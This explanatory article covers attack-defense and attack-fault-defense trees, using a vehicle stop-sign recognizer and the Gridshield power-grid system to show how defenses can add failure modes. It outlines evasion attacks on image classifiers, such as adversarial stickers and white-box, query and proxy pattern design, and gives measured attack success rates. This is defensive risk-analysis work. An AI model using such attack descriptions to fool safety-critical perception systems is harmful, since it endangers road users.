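# Adversarial machine learning defenses and their safety side effects in attack-defense trees

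## Attack trees, fault trees and the defenses of machine-learned components

An attack-defense tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker can reach a goal and the measures that can stop the attack. The goal is at the top, and the branches below break it into smaller steps until an analyst can judge each one separately. Security analysts use these trees to find weak points and decide which protections are worth their cost. The trees derive from fault trees, which safety engineers have used since the early 1960s to trace how the failure of small parts causes a whole machine to fail.

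Some of the systems under analysis now contain a component that learned its task from examples, such as a model that recognizes objects in camera images. An attacker can mislead such a model by altering its input, and researchers have proposed many defenses. But a defense changes how the component behaves even when nobody is attacking. A filter that removes an attacker's pattern from an image may also remove a detail the model needs, and a false alarm can make a vehicle brake in moving traffic. An analyst who draws the defense only as something that blocks attacks omits these failures and overestimates its benefit.

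### A stop-sign recognizer

As an example, an automated vehicle drives on ordinary roads with three identical cameras facing forward through the windshield. A trained model, the recognizer, uses their pictures to assign each road sign to a class, such as stop, yield or a speed limit. The recognizer needs usable pictures from at least two of the three cameras. Planning software uses the class to decide whether to brake. The person in the driver's seat does not watch the road but can take over after a few seconds' warning.

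The vehicle can miss a stop sign and cross a junction at speed, or it can brake hard when no sign requires it, and the car behind may run into it. The outcome to prevent is therefore any collision caused by a wrong response to a road sign. A narrower outcome, such as "the vehicle drives past a stop sign", would exclude crashes caused by needless stops from the tree. The attacker is someone on the street who can touch the sign but has no access to the vehicle or its software.

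### Leaves, gates and cut sets

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works downward through its causes. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga trace the method to Bell Labs, where engineers used it to analyze a ballistic missile. The leaves are basic events, failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates between the leaves and the top event specify how failures combine.

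The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. A voting gate, written k/N, has N inputs, and its output occurs if at least k of them occur. An AND gate is therefore the same as an N/N gate, and an OR gate the same as a 1/N gate. In the survey's example, a computer with three memory units can lose one and keep working, so the failures of the three units are the inputs to a 2/3 gate.

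An attack tree has the same shape, but its top event is the attacker's goal and its leaves are steps that the attacker carries out. The security researcher Bruce Schneier made attack trees popular in 1999. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, showed that the basic forms of the two, in which the order of events does not matter, are mathematically identical. Nothing in the logic therefore stops an analyst from hanging failures and attack steps on one tree. For the vehicle, the route through a missed stop sign looks like this:

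- Collision after a wrong response to a road sign (AND)
  - T: crossing traffic is in the junction
  - The vehicle does not recognize the stop sign (OR)
    - M: the recognizer misreads an unaltered sign
    - Too few usable pictures (2/3)
      - C1: camera 1 fails
      - C2: camera 2 fails
      - C3: camera 3 fails
    - An altered sign fools the recognizer (AND)
      - P: the attacker designs a pattern that the recognizer misreads
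      - S: the attacker sticks the pattern on the sign

The top event occurs when T ∧ (M ∨ (P ∧ S) ∨ at least two of C1, C2, C3) is true.

A cut set is a set of leaves that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any leaf would prevent that event. The minimal cut sets of this tree are {T, M}, {T, P, S}, {T, C1, C2}, {T, C1, C3} and {T, C2, C3}. The set {T, M, C1} also causes a collision, but it is not minimal because T and M are enough without the broken camera, C1. Engineers look at short cut sets first because they require fewer things to go wrong at once. The shortest in this tree is {T, M}, an ordinary misreading in front of crossing traffic, which involves no attacker.

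A single leaf may also feed several gates. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's computer example, two redundant processors share one power supply, so its failure alone stops the machine. If one cable supplied all three of the vehicle's cameras, traffic plus a broken cable would be a sixth minimal cut set, as short as {T, M}, and the spare camera would protect much less than one would expect from the 2/3 gate. A drawing with shared leaves is technically a directed acyclic graph, but it is still called a tree.

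### Two readings of the OR gate

Fault trees and attack trees differ in how they combine the probabilities assigned to their leaves. In a fault tree, the analyst wants the total probability that something goes wrong. For an OR gate over events a and b, this is P(a) + P(b) − P(a and b), where the subtraction avoids counting the overlap twice. In an attack tree, the value is usually the larger of P(a) and P(b), assuming that an attacker picks the more promising method.

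Budde and colleagues remark that many reviews overlook the difference between attack-tree and fault-tree calculations. They give a small tree that comes to 0.35 as an attack tree and 0.455 as a fault tree. An OR gate over leaves of 0.5 and 0.3, joined through an AND gate to a leaf of 0.7, reproduces both figures. The attack reading takes the larger value, 0.5, at the OR gate, which gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The fault reading, with independent leaves, gives 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.65 at the OR gate, and 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455.

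One reason for the attack reading is that the probability of a basic attack step is, as the same paper notes, very hard to know, whereas engineers can estimate how long a machine part lasts. The other is that attackers choose their steps. Most of the measures that *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) lists as typical describe the best case for the attacker: minimal time, cost and skill, and maximal probability and damage. If one step costs €3 and another €7, the minimal cost is €3 for an OR gate over them and €10 for an AND gate.

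Menon and Vidalis point out in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that an attacker's ability to choose also undermines two habits of safety engineering. Safety engineers usually multiply likelihood by consequence as if the two were independent, but larger consequences attract more attackers. They also rely on redundancy, which protects less against an attacker who targets it. Mud may cover only one of the three cameras' lenses, but a sticker on the sign appears in all three pictures.

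The OR gate in the vehicle's tree combines accidental failures with an attack, so neither rule applies automatically. Nobody chooses between a muddy lens and a sticker, so the attack adds to the accidental failures and the analyst should compute a total. If the attacker could either stick a pattern on the sign or project one onto it, those two methods would sit under their own OR gate, which would take the maximum. The maximum is right only for an attacker who commits to one method. It is too low if several people attack independently or one person can try again after failing.

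### Defenses in the tree

A plain attack tree has no nodes for the defender. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues added them in *Attack-defense trees* (2014), after a preliminary version in 2010. In their trees, a node can have children of its own kind, which break it down, and one child of the opposite kind, which counters it. The countering node can itself be countered, so the tree can represent alternating attacks and defenses to any depth.

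Their example is a data center where employees choose simple passwords, which attackers guess with a dictionary. The operator then requires strong passwords, which employees write on sticky notes or reuse on weaker services, where an attacker can find them. The center also hires a guard who carries the keys to every room, which gives attackers a reason to bribe or overpower the guard. Both measures create new vulnerabilities that cause harm only if an attacker exploits them, whereas the failures that matter for a machine-learned component often occur without an attacker.

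In later work, *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) represents a counter with an inhibition gate, which takes one input from each side. The gate outputs A ∧ ¬B, so event A passes upward unless B is active. In the paper's tree for the theft of user data, software updates block two of the attacker's routes to the credentials, but the attacker can disable the updates by hijacking DNS, the internet's address system. The tree has no defense against blackmailing the user. The children of an AND or OR gate must all come from the same side, attacker or defender, so the two sides meet only at inhibition gates. Switching on a defense can therefore never cause the top event in such a tree, as the next section proves.

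A road crew can defend the stop sign by inspecting it every morning and removing anything stuck to it. The analyst places an inhibition gate above the AND gate of P and S and makes the inspection its blocking input. While the inspection is active, {T, P, S} is no longer a cut set. If the attacker can wait until the crew has left, the analyst adds a second inhibition gate in which waiting blocks the inspection, making the attack possible again.

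The gate's name can mislead because safety engineers have long used an INHIBIT gate with a different meaning. As Ruijters and Stoelinga describe it, the output occurs if the input event occurs while a stated condition holds, which makes it a two-input AND gate. Crossing traffic, T, is such a condition. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) instead uses the INHIBIT hexagon for a condition that prevents a fault or an attack. Because the same symbol can stand for opposite rules, an analyst using someone else's diagram should check which one is intended. From here on, "inhibition gate" always means "A and not B".

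When Budde and colleagues compared the existing kinds of tree, they found none that combined attacks, accidental failures and defenses against attacks. Soltani and co-workers introduced one that combines all three, the attack-fault-defense tree, in 2024. Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* with a toy system that has two attack steps, A1 and A2, and two component failures, C1 and C2. The system fails if C1 and A1 both occur, or if at least two of A1, A2 and C2 do. It therefore has four minimal cut sets: {C1, A1}, {A1, A2}, {A1, C2} and {A2, C2}. Switching on defense D2 removes the last three. Switching on defense D1 lengthens {C1, A1} to {C3, C1, A1}, because D1 stops working only if a further component, C3, breaks down. With both defenses on, only {C3, C1, A1} remains.

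In this toy system, a defense deletes a cut set or makes it longer, and either change is an improvement. The main study, which covers the ground stations and software that operate satellites, treats defenses the same way. It lists 22 minimal cut sets and the defenses that are effective against each, though six have no effective defense. It lists no cut sets created by a defense, although its introduction includes the caveat that security measures may weaken safety.

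### Evasion attacks and five defenses

The attack branch of the vehicle's tree is an evasion attack, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make a trained model produce a wrong output. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) mention models that classified stop signs as speed limit signs, and an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs deceived a classifier. The prominent cases they discuss from outside the laboratory involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware. They include no doctored road signs, which matters when estimating how often a vehicle will encounter one.

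Adversarial training changes the model itself. Throughout training, developers generate altered inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data, so that the model learns to read signs despite the alterations. According to Vassilev and colleagues, stronger attacks during training make the model more resilient but usually make it somewhat less accurate on clean data.

Input preprocessing leaves the model unchanged and instead alters each picture before it reaches the model, for example by smoothing, compressing or denoising it. This is meant to destroy the pattern the attack depends on while keeping the sign legible.

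Anomaly detection adds a separate check for inputs that look like attacks. The detector raises an alarm but does not correct the reading, so the vehicle has to respond, for example by braking, slowing down or handing over to the person in the driver's seat. A false alarm triggers the same response as a correct one.

Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sources. The vehicle might compare its camera images with lidar, which measures distances by laser, or with a digital map of stop sign locations. A sticker that changes how a sign looks doesn't affect the map, but the designers must decide what the vehicle does when the map and cameras disagree.

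In an ensemble, several recognizers trained in different ways classify the same picture and vote on the result. The attacker has to mislead enough of them to change the outcome. How much harder this is than misleading a single model depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

### The locked door and the four relations between safety and security

Safety usually means the absence of unintended failures, and security the absence of malicious attacks. The two can conflict, as when a locked front door keeps burglars out but traps residents in a fire. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to compare fourteen ways of modeling safety and security together. It sorts the possible interactions between them into four relations taken from earlier work.

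Conditional dependency means that one property requires the other. The vehicle stops safely at signs only if nobody can replace the recognizer's software with their own. Mutual reinforcement means that a measure for one also serves the other. *Joint safety and security risk analysis in industrial cyber-physical systems* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fire protection in a data center, which preserves both the building and the data. Antagonism means that a measure for either property can weaken the other, as with the locked door. The same survey describes a luxury car that unlocks its doors when it rolls over, which helps the occupants but makes a break-in easier. Conversely, a login check that keeps intruders away from a safety-critical function also delays the people who need it. Independence means that neither property affects the other. For example, explosion-proofing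 a plant makes it safer but does not directly affect its information security.

Kolb and colleagues define antagonism in trees strictly: two unwanted events depend on a shared third event, one of them through a NOT gate, so that one or the other occurs whether or not the third does. The door fits this definition because it is always either locked or unlocked. Some defenses with side effects don't fit it, including adversarial training, which only changes probabilities. It may make the recognizer a little worse on clean signs and much better on altered ones, but on most days the vehicle will stop correctly either way. Whether the loss or the gain matters more depends on how often anyone attacks.

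None of the fourteen approaches had a construct specifically for modeling the interaction of safety and security, or a measure of the trade-off between them. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a systematic review of 213 publications, found that researchers concentrate on the harmful relations between the two and barely analyze the beneficial ones. This imbalance matters for the recognizer because a single defense can both help and harm safety. A digital map helps the vehicle find a stop sign hidden by a sticker or an overgrown hedge, but a map that is a month out of date can make the vehicle brake for a sign that the road crew has removed.

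## How to draw a defense that can also cause a failure

A standard attack-defense tree cannot represent a crash caused by an out-of-date map. An analyst can draw the map as a defense and add ways for the attacker to defeat it, but no arrangement of the nodes lets the map cause the top event. This follows from a theorem about the trees, and the proof shows which rule an analyst must drop to represent the crash.

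### Why defenses in an attack-defense tree can only help

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, in *Computational Aspects of Attack–Defense Trees*, turn each tree into a logical formula. Some formulas describe goals of the attacker and others describe goals of the defender. If *a* stands for any single action of the attacker and *d* for any single action of the defender, two rules generate all of them:

- An attack formula is *a*, or attack ∨ attack, or attack ∧ attack, or attack ∧ ¬defense.
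- A defense formula is *d*, or defense ∨ defense, or defense ∧ defense, or defense ∧ ¬attack.

The last option in each rule is an inhibition gate. In the vehicle's tree, the attacker designs a pattern (P) and sticks it on the sign (S), which gives the attack formula P ∧ S. The road crew's morning inspection (I) is a defense formula, so P ∧ S ∧ ¬I is still an attack formula. If the attacker can wait until the crew has left (W), the defense formula becomes I ∧ ¬W and the attack formula becomes P ∧ S ∧ ¬(I ∧ ¬W).

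The proof tracks how switching on each action can change a formula's truth value. A formula is positive in an action if switching on the action can never turn the formula from true to false, and negative if doing so can never turn it from false to true. An action that does not occur in a formula has no effect on it, so the formula is both positive and negative in that action.

Kordy and colleagues prove that every attack formula is positive in all attacker actions and negative in all defender actions, and that every defense formula has the opposite directions. They begin with single actions and work up through the rules:

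1. A formula that consists of one attacker action is positive in that action, and no other action occurs in it.
2. With 0 for false and 1 for true, an AND gate outputs the smallest of its inputs and an OR gate the largest. If switching on an action lowers none of the inputs, it cannot lower the output, and if it raises none of them, it cannot raise the output. Joining two attack formulas with either gate therefore preserves their directions.
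3. In attack ∧ ¬defense, the defense formula is positive in defender actions and negative in attacker actions. The negation reverses both. This gives ¬defense the same directions as the attack formula beside it, and step 2 applies again.

The same steps with the roles swapped cover the defense formulas. An attack goal at the root is therefore negative in every defense, so switching on a defense may prevent the top event or make no difference, but cannot cause it. In the drawing, the two sides connect only through the blocking input of an inhibition gate, and a defense's effect reverses each time it passes through one. Every path from a defense leaf to an attacker's root crosses between the sides an odd number of times, so the effect ends up reversed.

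This argument assumes that no action belongs to both the attacker and the defender. The three steps give the attacker's actions one direction and the defender's actions the other, so a shared action would get both directions and the conclusion would fail. Kordy and colleagues call the assumption crucial and give a small example of what happens without it. The formula X ∧ ¬Y is positive in X and negative in Y, and Y ∧ ¬X is the reverse. Joining them with an OR gate gives a formula that is true when exactly one of X and Y is on. Switching on Y makes this formula true if X is off and false if X is on, so Y has no single direction.

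The theorem is useful because it lets existing software for attack trees handle trees with defenses too. Replacing each defense with its opposite, such as "nobody inspects the sign", turns an attack-defense tree into a plain attack tree, which every attack-tree algorithm can process. An analyst can't use this shortcut if one action serves both the attacker and the defender.

Copae and colleagues enforce the same separation by requiring all children of an AND or OR gate to come from one side. An AND gate over "the vehicle uses the map" and "the map is out of date" leads to the collision, so it would have to be on the attacker's side, but using the map is a defense. The outdated map is also hard to place because it is nobody's deliberate action. Relabeling it as an attack step would be inaccurate and would still leave a defense under an attacker's gate.

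### The side-effect formula

Let A be the attack, D the defense and F the failure that the defense can bring with it. The smallest formula that contains both effects of D is:

top event = (A ∧ ¬D) ∨ (D ∧ F)

The formula reduces to A when the defense is off and to F when the defense is on. Switching on the defense therefore prevents the top event if there is an attack but no failure, and causes it if there is a failure but no attack. This means the formula is neither positive nor negative in D. Each half of the formula is one or the other on its own, and the conflict arises at the OR gate that joins them, as with X and Y.

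Safety engineers call a fault tree non-coherent if repairing a part, or switching something off, can cause the top event. For such trees they list prime implicants, which are minimal cut sets that may also contain events that must *not* happen. The prime implicants of the side-effect formula are {A, not D}, {D, F} and {A, F}. The set {A, F} is easy to overlook because it does not contain D. It describes an attack that happens when the defense would cause a failure, so the top event occurs whether the defense is on or off.

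For the vehicle, suppose the designers add an anomaly detector that brakes hard whenever it reports an altered sign. To keep the example small, suppose also that it catches every sticker. The tree becomes:

- Collision after a wrong response to a road sign (OR)
  - The vehicle crosses the junction in front of other traffic (AND)
    - T: crossing traffic is in the junction
    - The vehicle does not recognize the stop sign (OR)
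      - M: the recognizer misreads an unaltered sign
      - Too few usable pictures (2/3 of C1, C2 and C3)
      - An altered sign fools the recognizer (inhibition gate)
        - Input: P and S, the attacker designs a pattern and sticks it on the sign
        - Blocked by D: the detector is on
  - The vehicle brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it (AND)
    - D: the detector is on
    - FA: the detector raises a false alarm
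    - R: a car is following too closely to stop

The last AND gate and its three leaves are the side-effect branch. It joins the tree above T because a rear-end crash does not require crossing traffic. Placing the branch beside the inhibition gate would make every such crash depend on T, so the tree would understate the danger. D appears twice in the outline but must be one shared leaf. With two separate leaves, the software may treat the same vehicle's detector as on when it raises false alarms and off when someone attaches a sticker.

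With the detector off, the tree has the same five minimal cut sets as the original. Turning the detector on replaces {T, P, S} with {FA, R}. The number of sets stays at five, but the new set has two events instead of three and can occur without an attacker.

D is absent from these lists because the defender chooses it in advance. The analyst first sets which defenses are in use, then works out which attack steps and failures are enough to cause the top event. Each defense can be in use or not, so *n* defenses require 2<sup>n</sup> lists. The vehicle's five kinds of defense give 32 lists, and ten would give 1,024.

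### Where defense leaves may appear

An attack-fault-defense tree can include the side-effect branch. Soltani, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Safety-Security Analysis via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, define the tree as a graph with one root, no cycles and six types of node. Basic attack steps, basic component failures and basic defense steps are leaves, and the other three types are AND, OR and inhibition gates. An inhibition gate has exactly two children, and the analyst marks which one blocks the other. Any leaves may sit under an AND or OR gate, so D can share an AND gate with FA and R. A node may also have several parents, so the same D can block the sticker attack.

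The authors use a voting gate in their example but leave it out of their formal list of gates. AND and OR gates can reproduce it. For instance, the vehicle's 2/3 gate is an OR gate over the three possible pairs of failed cameras.

The analyst evaluates a tree by marking each leaf as 0 or 1 and calculating upward through the gates. A cut set is a set of attack steps and failures that gives the root the value 1 *under a stated set of defenses*. It is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a cut set under the same defenses. The statement "{FA, R} is a minimal cut set" is therefore incomplete without the condition that the detector is on.

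Soltani, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga explain that earlier attack-defense trees divide events into those that help the system and those that harm it. They drop this division and let any event block any other, even when both are harmful. In an ordinary fault tree, adding failures to a cut set always gives another cut set, but in their trees it may not. For example, if an analyst adds a breakdown that stops the vehicle before it reaches the junction, and lets it block the collision, {T, M} is still a cut set but {T, M, breakdown} is not. A minimal cut set in these trees therefore also depends on certain other events *not* happening, and it does not list those events.

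The 2024 definition thus allows harmful defenses. According to the paper, a defense could in principle add minimal cut sets or shorten existing ones, but the paper's small worked example contains neither case. The example has five single-element cut sets and two defenses. One defense removes two of the sets, and the other adds a second element to the remaining three.

### Other drawings and what they leave out

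A side-effect branch shows both effects of a defense in one tree, but the resulting lists can still mislead. A manager who sees only the list for the finished vehicle will find {FA, R}, a false alarm and a close follower, but the entry doesn't show that this set exists only because of the detector. The analyst has to compare the lists with and without the detector and mark the entries that appear only with it.

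Another method is to use a NOT gate in a component fault tree, which engineers assemble from modules, one for each part of the system. Kolb and colleagues describe versions that include security, where attack steps are basic events like any others. The door from their example becomes a single event that feeds both the break-in and the trapping of the residents, with a NOT gate on one of the two connections. Existing fault-tree software still applies, but they point out that an analyst who no longer separates attacks from failures cannot study trade-offs between the two.

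The NOT gate also changes the defense, D, from a decision into a fault-tree event with probability *q*. If D is independent of A and F, the side-effect formula gives a top-event probability of (1 − *q*) × P(A) + *q* × P(F). With P(A) = 0.01, P(F) = 0.03 and *q* = 0.5, the result is 0.02, but a vehicle's actual risk is 0.01 without the detector and 0.03 with it. The analyst should therefore calculate once with *q* = 0 and once with *q* = 1. Software that simplifies negations by treating them as always true reduces the formula to A ∨ (D ∧ F), so it wrongly reports the sticker attack as a cut set even when the detector blocks it.

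Attack-fault trees combine attack steps and failures but have no defense nodes, and they also lack a NOT gate. Kolb and colleagues describe a workaround that they call somewhat artificial. It uses two leaves, one for an event and one for its opposite, with parameters set so that each has probability 0 while the other is active. The two leaves look unrelated in the drawing, and someone who changes the parameters of one can break the connection without noticing.

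Security and safety engineers can also keep separate trees that share only the defense. The security tree contains A ∧ ¬D and the safety tree contains D ∧ F. D can only help prevent failure in the first tree and can only contribute to it in the second, so ordinary algorithms work on both, and each team can maintain its own model. The survey by Kolb and colleagues includes a related method that uses a Bayesian network, a graph of events linked by conditional probabilities. The network has one root for safety and another for security, and a locked door influences both. The door need only make one problem more likely and the other less likely. This suits a defense such as adversarial training, which changes error rates rather than switching a failure on or off.

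Combinations of attacks and faults are harder to see when the security and safety teams keep separate trees. A sticker might fool the recognizer only when mud already covers a camera, and neither tree would contain that cut set. Neither tree gives the overall probability of a collision from all causes, either. If the detector is no longer in use, the security team may remove it from its model while the safety team keeps counting its false alarms.

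The most compact method attaches a penalty to the defense node. Copae and colleagues assign a cost to each defense and each attack step. In their example, defenses that cost 5 and 10 cost 15 together. They use these costs to plot trade-off curves between the defender's cost and the attacker's. An analyst could add the expected harm from false alarms to a detector's cost. The tree would then need no side-effect branch and would keep the convenient property that defenses only help.

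A fixed penalty is reasonable for the road crew's wages, which are the same whatever else happens on the road. It is a poor fit for crashes, because the harm from a false alarm depends on whether a car is following closely. A penalty has no inputs, so the analyst cannot connect it to R or draw a second defense that reduces it, such as gentler braking. Adding penalties can also count the same crash twice. If low sun makes two detectors raise a false alarm together, the vehicle brakes once, but the sum includes two penalties. An analyst should prefer the side-effect branch to a penalty whenever a side effect can combine with other events in the tree.

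### Gridshield

*Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield* (Soltani, Ozceylan et al., 2026) applies an attack-fault-defense tree to a defense that does create new cut sets. Gridshield protects power grids from overload when many electric vehicles charge at once. A sender measures the load on critical equipment, such as a transformer. If the load is too high, the sender broadcasts a command over a local radio link, and receivers inside the chargers reduce the charging power. Gridshield is a last-resort defense that works alongside fuses and the load management software that charger manufacturers often supply. Like the vehicle's detector, it monitors a signal, determines whether something is wrong and acts on the result, although it has no machine-learned component.

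The top event is an overload of the equipment. Experts in software, electrical engineering and other fields helped to develop the tree over several rounds. It contains two defenses, Gridshield itself and a sanity check on the sensor readings that the load management software uses. For the calculation, the study assumes four receivers, of which at least three must fail before the chargers as a group do the wrong thing. The numbers of minimal cut sets are:

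| Active defenses | 1 element | 2 elements | 3 elements | 4 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanity check | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gridshield | 5 | 0 | 32 | 76 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 32 | 76 |

Without defenses, any one of twelve events can overload the equipment, including a spoofed sensor, missing data and too many cars. The sanity check eliminates none of these events, but the three that involve false or missing readings now cause an overload only if the check also fails.

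Gridshield reduces the twelve to five, but only one of the five, a sensor bug, was on the original list. The other four are a physical attack on the sensor, a second software bug, a second human error and an insider attack. These four can cause an overload because Gridshield can intervene when it should not. The 2024 paper describes this as a branch from the Gridshield leaf toward the top event, blocked when consumption exceeds production. If a false command cuts charging while local solar panels are producing more than the neighborhood uses, the surplus presumably has to flow through the equipment Gridshield is meant to protect.

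Some of the old sets are missing from the shorter list of single events even though they can still contribute to an overload, so the list is less reassuring than it looks. With Gridshield on, the failure labeled NC can still contribute if the sensor bug or the physical attack on the sensor also disables Gridshield. But either of those two events is now enough to cause an overload without NC, so the combination is not minimal and is left off the list.

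The 108 longer sets come from failures of three of the four receivers, which can be chosen in four ways. In the sets of size 3, each chosen receiver fails either because an attacker jams its radio command or because of a fault labeled CF. This gives 4 × 2³ = 32 sets. The sets of size 4 also contain an attack step that sends malicious commands, which makes a third kind of receiver fault possible. Each of the three receivers then has three possible faults, but at least one must have the new kind, or the malicious commands would be unnecessary. This gives 4 × (3³ − 2³) = 76 sets.

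Gridshield raises the total number of minimal cut sets from 12 to 113, yet the system has fewer single points of failure. The number of cut sets is a poor measure of risk. Soltani and colleagues point out that it can even rise as the system becomes more reliable. By their formulas, four receivers would produce 54 of the longer sets if two had to fail and 108 if three had to fail, although three simultaneous failures are harder to bring about than two.

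With both defenses on, three single-element sets remain: the second bug, the second human error and the insider attack. The sanity check lengthens the set containing the sensor bug and the set containing the physical attack on the sensor, which exists only because of Gridshield. An analyst who tested each defense separately would miss this second benefit, because the physical attack isn't on the list for the sanity check alone. Drawing up a list for every combination of defenses avoids this omission.

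The layout of the results table also affects how easily readers can see the minimal cut sets that a defense creates. In the satellite study by Soltani and colleagues, each row holds one minimal cut set and the defenses that are effective against it, so there is no natural row for a set that a defense creates. The Gridshield table has a column for each combination of defenses, so new sets stand out as entries with no counterpart in the first column. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) provides a query language for questions about a single setting.

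Soltani and colleagues then worked with experts to rate the sets for Gridshield, scoring the probability of each failure and the effort of each attack step as low, medium or high. A set receives the probability of its rarest failure and the effort of its hardest step. If it contains no failure, its probability is "certain", meaning that it works whenever the attacker completes the steps. By these ratings, Gridshield removes three high-probability sets that required no attacker, but adds low-effort attacks that require no accidental failure. The ratings are less dependable than the counts, because the study's histogram places the 76 four-element sets at high effort and medium probability, while its text places sets of this type at medium effort and low probability.

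### The remote-access decision

The analysis was relevant to a dispute about Gridshield's design. In the original concept, the modules communicate only by local radio, so nobody can break into them over the internet, but a technician has to visit each site to update the software or change a setting. Some of the people involved wanted remote access for maintenance. In the tree, remote access adds the insider attack, in which someone misuses that access. A local-only design removes this attack, so with both defenses on there would be two single points of failure instead of three.

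The insider attack is also the worst of the three by the study's ratings. With both defenses on, only one set in the histogram combines low effort with "certain" probability. That set must be the insider attack, because the physical attack on the sensor now works only if the sanity check fails. The insider attack is also the only attack on Gridshield itself that does not require the attacker to be on site. Soltani and colleagues warn that a weakness in a central control system could expose every Gridshield module in the field. A cut set for one site does not show this difference in scale, because an insider attack and a bug each count as one element.

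The designers nevertheless chose remote access, with additional controls and monitoring. Soltani and colleagues present the decision as an example of how the tree turns an abstract security concern into a trade-off that engineers can quantify. But the tree contains only the disadvantage of remote access. None of the cut sets includes its advantage, faster and cheaper maintenance, although quick updates might well shorten the time a newly discovered bug remains dangerous. The designers had to weigh that benefit separately against the risk shown in the tree.

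The amount of risk they were accepting is less clear than the single-element set implies. Soltani and colleagues write that an insider attack would overload the equipment only if there were also excess production and a simultaneous failure of the load management software. Otherwise the attacker could switch off the chargers, which would inconvenience drivers without damaging the grid. Yet if {insider attack} is a cut set, the insider attack must be sufficient when no other attack step or failure occurs. Excess production may be missing from the set because the tree represents it as the absence of a blocking event, and cut sets do not list absent events. That does not explain why the software failure is missing. Before relying on a single-element set, an analyst should trace its path to the root and write down every condition that must hold on that path.

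The other two single points of failure, the second bug and the second human error, exist in both designs, with or without remote access, so the team prioritized measures such as reviewing the sender's code.

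## Where to attach a defense and how much of the attack it blocks

The inhibition gates used so far treat every defense as if it blocked an attack completely. The road crew's morning inspection may come close to that. Most defenses of a machine-learned component only make an attack succeed less often, and against some attacks they do nothing. An analyst can represent this in five steps:

1. List the attacks by what the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch.
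2. Attach each defense to the lowest node that covers every attack someone has tested it against.
3. Replace "blocked or not" with the success rate that testers measured while the defense was on.
4. Add the ways of defeating the defense as counter-nodes.
5. Recompute the tree with the attacker free to switch to the best remaining route.

### Listing the attacks

In the vehicle's tree, the leaf P, "the attacker designs a pattern that the recognizer misreads", covers three kinds of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the recognizer and uses its internals to calculate which changes will mislead it. In a query attack, the attacker cannot see inside the recognizer but can show it pictures and observe the results, for instance by renting the same car and driving past test signs. In a proxy attack, the attacker designs the pattern on a similar model, such as a free one from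 the internet, and hopes that the vehicle's recognizer misreads it too.

Attacks also differ in how much of the sign the attacker has to touch. A sticker covers part of the sign, a poster replaces its whole face, and a projector needs no contact. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also separates hiding attacks, which make a system miss a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that isn't there. A hiding attack belongs in the branch with T, the crossing traffic. An appearing attack makes the vehicle brake for no reason, so it belongs beside the false alarm in the branch with R, the car that follows too closely.

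Surveys can help an analyst notice missing entries. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) sorts 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception by sensor, attack stage, goal, attacker knowledge and test environment, and identifies 20 attack methods. *SoK: A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access to the computer itself: remote software, privileged software, digital hardware and physical hardware. The attacker on the street has none of these on the victim's vehicle, but anyone who buys the same model of car has physical access to an identical recognizer.

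### Choosing the node

With these distinctions, the hiding attacks on the stop sign look like this:

- An attack hides the stop sign from the recognizer (OR)
  - Sticker attack (AND)
    - S: the attacker sticks the pattern on the sign
    - The attacker designs the pattern (OR)
      - P1: with a copy of the recognizer
      - P2: by testing patterns on the same model of car
      - P3: on a publicly available model
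  - L: the attacker projects a misleading pattern onto the sign

The inspection removes stickers regardless of how the attacker designed them, so its inhibition gate belongs directly above the sticker attack. If the gate were one level higher, the tree would wrongly show the inspection blocking the projector attack too.

Suppose the developers tested adversarial training against patterns from P1 and P3 but not P2. The lowest node that covers both tested attacks is the OR gate over all three, but attaching the defense there would also credit it with blocking P2. The analyst should instead draw two inhibition gates, one above P1 and one above P3, and connect the same defense leaf to both. P2 then counts as unblocked until someone tests the defense against it.

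### Measuring what remains

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, define the attack success rate as 1 minus the robust accuracy, separately for each pair of attack and model. Measurements by Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, illustrate why the pairs matter. They trained an image classifier once in the ordinary way and once with adversarial training, on small photographs in ten classes. They then attacked both versions with PGD, a white-box method that repeatedly nudges the picture in the direction that increases the model's error, and with Square Attack, a query method that tries out random square patches. Neither attack could change a pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The classifiers' accuracy was:

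| Training | No attack | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

By the definition above, Square Attack succeeds against the adversarially trained model 18.68% of the time. But that model misreads 17.40% of the pictures without an attack, and the vehicle's tree already includes these errors under M. To avoid counting them twice, the analyst needs the share of correctly read pictures that the attack makes the model misread. If an attack never corrects an ordinary mistake, this is 1 − 81.32/82.60, or 1.5%. The same calculation gives 37.5% for PGD. Against the ordinary model, the figures are 54.2% for Square Attack and 97.6% for PGD.

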